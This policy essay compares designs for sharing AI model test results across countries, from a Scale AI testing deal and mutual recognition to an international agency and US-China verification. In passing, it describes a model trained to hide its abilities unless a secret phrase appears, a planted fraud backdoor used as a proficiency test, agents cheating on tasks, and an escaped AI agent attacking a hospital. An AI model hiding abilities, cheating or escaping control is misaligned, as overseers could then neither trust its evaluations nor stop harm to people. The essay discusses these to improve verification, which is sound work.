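In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, agreed to design tests together, which Scale would run. Developers of any size could volunteer to test a model once and, "if desired", share the results with a global network of government institutes. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, at great cost, and still struggle to meet demand.

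This would save Kestrel's maker three rounds of testing. But if the single test was in English, all four governments would receive the same reassuring 95%. Their officials might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, even though it came from a single report.

Governments would also not be bound to act on the result, and the agreement, as Scale describes it, includes no way to settle a dispute. A government that doubted the result would have to negotiate its own test.

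Scale compared its tests to college readiness tests, which applicants can often take several times before sending only their best score. A developer that decides what to share after seeing the result can similarly repeat the test and share only its best result. It would be better to make the developer name the recipients before the test starts and send them the result automatically.

The subjects Scale mentioned were maths, reasoning and coding, so a good score would be better evidence of Kestrel's usefulness than of its safety. Scale also became less independent in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company for more than $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Any other developer that used Scale after that would have been showing an unreleased model to a firm almost half owned by a competitor. A single tester for the whole world needs the trust of every developer, which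 it can lose through one investment.

### Mutual recognition among accredited testers

Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's results or certificates as long as the tester is accredited. The system already exists for ordinary products. A laboratory in Osaka that measures lead in toys is accredited by a Japanese body, and accreditation bodies from other countries regularly inspect that body. A buyer in Germany can therefore rely on the laboratory without visiting it. Two international associations organise this, ILAC for laboratories and the IAF for organisations that issue certificates.

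*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending both networks to AI. It argues that certification would also give regulators political cover for accepting foreign products, since they could point to an accredited third party. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' arrangements for governing AI, counts membership of these networks as one indicator of whether a country can cooperate across borders. For now this indicator is weak, because an accreditation body may be excellent at checking laboratories that test toys but have nobody who can tell whether an AI tester drew out a model's full ability.

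ILAC's arrangement has operated since 2001, and its practice of limiting accreditation to a listed set of tests, called a scope, would be useful for AI. A British laboratory's certificate for Kestrel might cover "refusal of fraud requests, in English". Japan could accept that part and order only the missing test in Japanese, which would reveal the 70% figure. The company would avoid most of the repeat testing, and Japan wouldn't mistake an English result for a Japanese one.

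Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory that repeatedly measures too little lead, for example, stands out. An organiser could do the same with AI by sending several testers a model with a planted fault, such as one trained to help with fraud whenever a request mentions a certain fictional bank, and seeing which testers find it. The network's joint exercises were a start, but they compared scores on models whose faults nobody knew in advance.

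The arrangement works best when everyone agrees on what they are measuring. Laboratories in Osaka and Hamburg use the same definition of lead, but AI testers still disagree about whether an agent that cheated on a task should count as having solved it.

One tester's mistake can also spread to every country that accepts its certificates. Brundage and colleagues explain that in the EU, the maker of a high-risk product must have an accredited assessor, called a notified body, review the design, test it and report. Approval from any one notified body opens the whole EU market. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone under this system. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system, and the company hid the silicone from its inspectors. By the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010, hundreds of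 thousands of women around the world had the implants. The EU later introduced unannounced inspections, which AI auditors would need too.

### One audit for five medical regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program avoids some of these problems by letting regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit report while making their own decisions about devices. An approved auditor visits a manufacturer once and checks its quality system against an international standard and the extra requirements of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. If the auditor finds a serious problem, it must alert those countries' regulators within days.

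The programme began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. Canada has required it for most kinds of device since 2019. The American regulator accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. This is a decent record, but it mostly shows that regulators find the programme useful and doesn't prove that devices became safer. The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, as in most of the AI arrangements. The EU has taken part only as an observer.

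The programme examines the manufacturer, so it suits auditing AI companies better than testing Kestrel. A developer's security, monitoring and incident records are largely the same wherever it sells. One team could check them for everyone, with short appendices for Japan and Europe. A model's behaviour depends more on language and local use, so a single test would miss more.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

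Aviation regulators go further and rely on each other's approval of the product itself. The country where an aircraft's manufacturer is based certifies the design, and other countries usually accept most of that work after a limited review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certifies Boeing's designs.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, and other regulators followed. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA at first said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March.

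Experts from nine foreign authorities joined the FAA and NASA to review the certification. They found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess Boeing's work independently. It had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. The foreign regulators that accepted the FAA's certificate had therefore relied partly on Boeing, probably without realising how much.

Regulators took years to regain confidence in the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, but the EU's regulator waited until January 2021, after doing its own design review and test flights. It also set different conditions, such as letting pilots switch off a false stall warning. China approved the required changes only in December 2021. The EU's regulator said it would examine American designs more closely in future, but it kept the recognition agreement.

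The home regulator has the best access to a model, but it may also be the slowest to act against an important national company, as the FAA was with Boeing. If Japan recognised British approval of Kestrel, it should therefore keep the right to suspend sales without waiting for the British regulator. It should also be able to read the test records and find out how much of the testing the developer did itself.

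### Certifying countries

An international body could judge how well each country regulates AI models, without handling the models itself. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose this in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Governments would agree on minimum standards, and a new international organisation would certify countries that had adopted and enforced them. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from an uncertified country, or AI developed with its help. They could also stop selling that country the chips it needs to build advanced AI.

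Only British regulators would see Kestrel and its test results. The proposed organisation would check whether those regulators had the laws, staff and will to do their job. The paper compares this to the way the UN's aviation agency audits countries' safety oversight.

Britain might not be certified, because AISI cannot make a developer submit to testing or stop a release. If the standard required either power, Kestrel's maker would lose its export markets until Britain passed a law granting it, even if the model was safe. This seems harsh, but the proposal is meant to put pressure on governments. It would also discourage safe havens more than the other designs would, because a developer that moved to a country with no rules would lose access to most of its customers.

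This design has two serious difficulties. First, the import ban is credible only if the largest producers of AI join. If the United States stayed out, Japan would have to ban products that used American AI, which it almost certainly would not do. Second, a country's certificate is weak evidence about any one product. The United States would have passed almost any audit of its aviation system in 2017, the year it approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

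### An international body that tests models

The most ambitious design would have an international agency do the testing. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a similar arrangement, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a certain level of capability or resources, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment.

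For Kestrel, the agency would either hold a copy of the model in a secure data centre or test it on the company's computers under supervision. Its staff would come from many countries, so it could test in Japanese from the start. Every member would get the same verdict, and countries too poor to run an institute would benefit most. A government or company that disagreed would presumably appeal to the agency's governing board.

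The IAEA's record is mixed. In the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency gained wider powers as a result. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto the response.

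AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh, because a thief can copy a model onto a few hard drives. An agency that held the most capable models and a list of what each could be made to do would also attract spies, and its own staff might report to their governments. Because of these risks, the United States and China are unlikely to hand over their best models, and without those models the agency would have little to test.

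| Design | Who holds the model | Who sees sensitive results | Who is bound | How disagreements end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, separate tests | The developer, which gives each institute access | Each institute sees its own | Nobody, except under national law | Each country decides for itself |
| One test, shared if the developer agrees | The developer, which gives one tester access | The tester, the developer and the governments it chooses | Nobody | No set procedure |
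| Mutual recognition | The developer, which gives one accredited tester access | The tester; foreign regulators see the certificate and perhaps the report | Countries that signed the agreement, within the certificate's scope | Regulators talk, and can suspend recognition |
| Certification of countries | The developer, under its home country's rules | The home regulator | Member countries, through trade rules | The international body can withdraw a country's certificate |
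| An international tester | The agency, or the developer under its supervision | The agency's staff, and perhaps member governments | Member countries and their developers | The agency's governing board decides |

### When a second test is worth paying for

Some duplicate testing is wasteful, but a second test can also catch what the first one missed if the testers don't have the same blind spots. Supporters of shared testing usually treat duplication as waste.

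If four testers each have a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw in Kestrel and work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. That chance rises to just over 20% if they all use the same method and there is a 20% chance that the method cannot reveal the flaw. In this case, each tester finds the flaw 87.5% of the time when the method can reveal it, so each still has a 70% chance overall (0.8 × 0.875).

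A single test would miss the flaw 30% of the time. Three more tests with the same method would lower that risk only to about 20%, while three independent ones would nearly remove it. Governments that plan to run identical software four times could run it once or twice instead and save most of the money. For the worst dangers, they should pay for a second team that writes its own test.

### Different definitions of harm

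Mutual recognition also assumes that countries want to test for the same things. An online casino is legal in Britain with a licence but illegal in Japan, so a British tester would have no reason to check whether Kestrel helps people play roulette online. Altman and his co-authors wanted their agency to leave such questions to each country and focus on risks to humanity's survival.

Countries don't agree on which models to examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the governments it studied address the same four functions but differ in almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, including Singapore, which uses only the type of output. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself and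 add a numerical threshold. If Kestrel took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would exceed the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A smaller version trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would not, but it would produce the same kinds of content, so Singapore's definition would treat the two alike.

Governments probably agree most that chatbots should not assist with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, but they are least willing to share test results on these subjects. A tester could share its conclusion and the number of attempts but keep the method secret. A country receiving the results, such as Japan, would then have to decide how far to trust the tester, much as Americans do with their government's classified benchmark.

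Sovereignty also limits every design, as Britain's temporary loss of access to American models showed. Even a well-designed agreement with Britain might not give Japan access to those models if the US government objected.

### The US-China dialogue

Allies at least start with some trust. China and the United States each need to know about the other's most dangerous models, but both have strong reasons not to show their own.

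The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

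Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced the next day that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply.

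Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be extremely hard to check anyway, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or just accepted the computer's advice.

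If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, a warning channel between the two governments could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel depends on each government to report its own accidents, so it provides no independent evidence about either country's models.

### Checking a rival's claims

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could improve verification. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "The model on sale is the one we tested" is much easier to check than "Our models are safe," which is too broad.

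Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could mean inspectors who read records and interview staff. Proof could be mathematical evidence that a company ran the calculation it claims to have run. Infrastructure could include chips or data centres that record how much computing power a project uses. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

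A neutral test site could combine several of these methods. It might be a data centre in a third country, with hardware that both sides had inspected.

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, but nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model onto a sealed computer at the site, which checks the fingerprint.
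3. Each government submits its test questions. Only results that both sides agreed to release in advance leave the computer, and the staff then destroy its storage.
4. Later, the developer proves that its public product runs on weights with the same fingerprint. It could use trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For large models, such proofs still take far more computing power than the calculation itself.

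Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could measure the plutonium in a warhead component and show only a red or green light, so that inspectors could confirm what the component was without learning its design. The technology looked workable, but the governments never put it into use.

The AI version is also vulnerable to a developer who trains a model to seem incompetent unless a request contains a secret phrase. The fingerprint at the test site would match the public product, and every test would be genuine, but the results would badly understate what the model could do. Testers might recover the hidden ability by training the model further, but the developer would have to permit that, and it would make a leak more likely.

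The testers also have secrets. If the NSA sent its classified hacking questions to a computer that Chinese engineers had inspected, it would risk revealing which attacks it fears most. China's security services would have the same worry. A neutral site is therefore better suited at first to questions both sides are willing to publish.

As an even simpler first step, an American and a Chinese institute could each run the same public hacking tasks on a model whose weights anyone can download, such as China's Kimi K3, and compare scores. Neither side would have to reveal any weights, and the engineers would learn whether they can agree on a measurement before their governments ask them to verify a promise.
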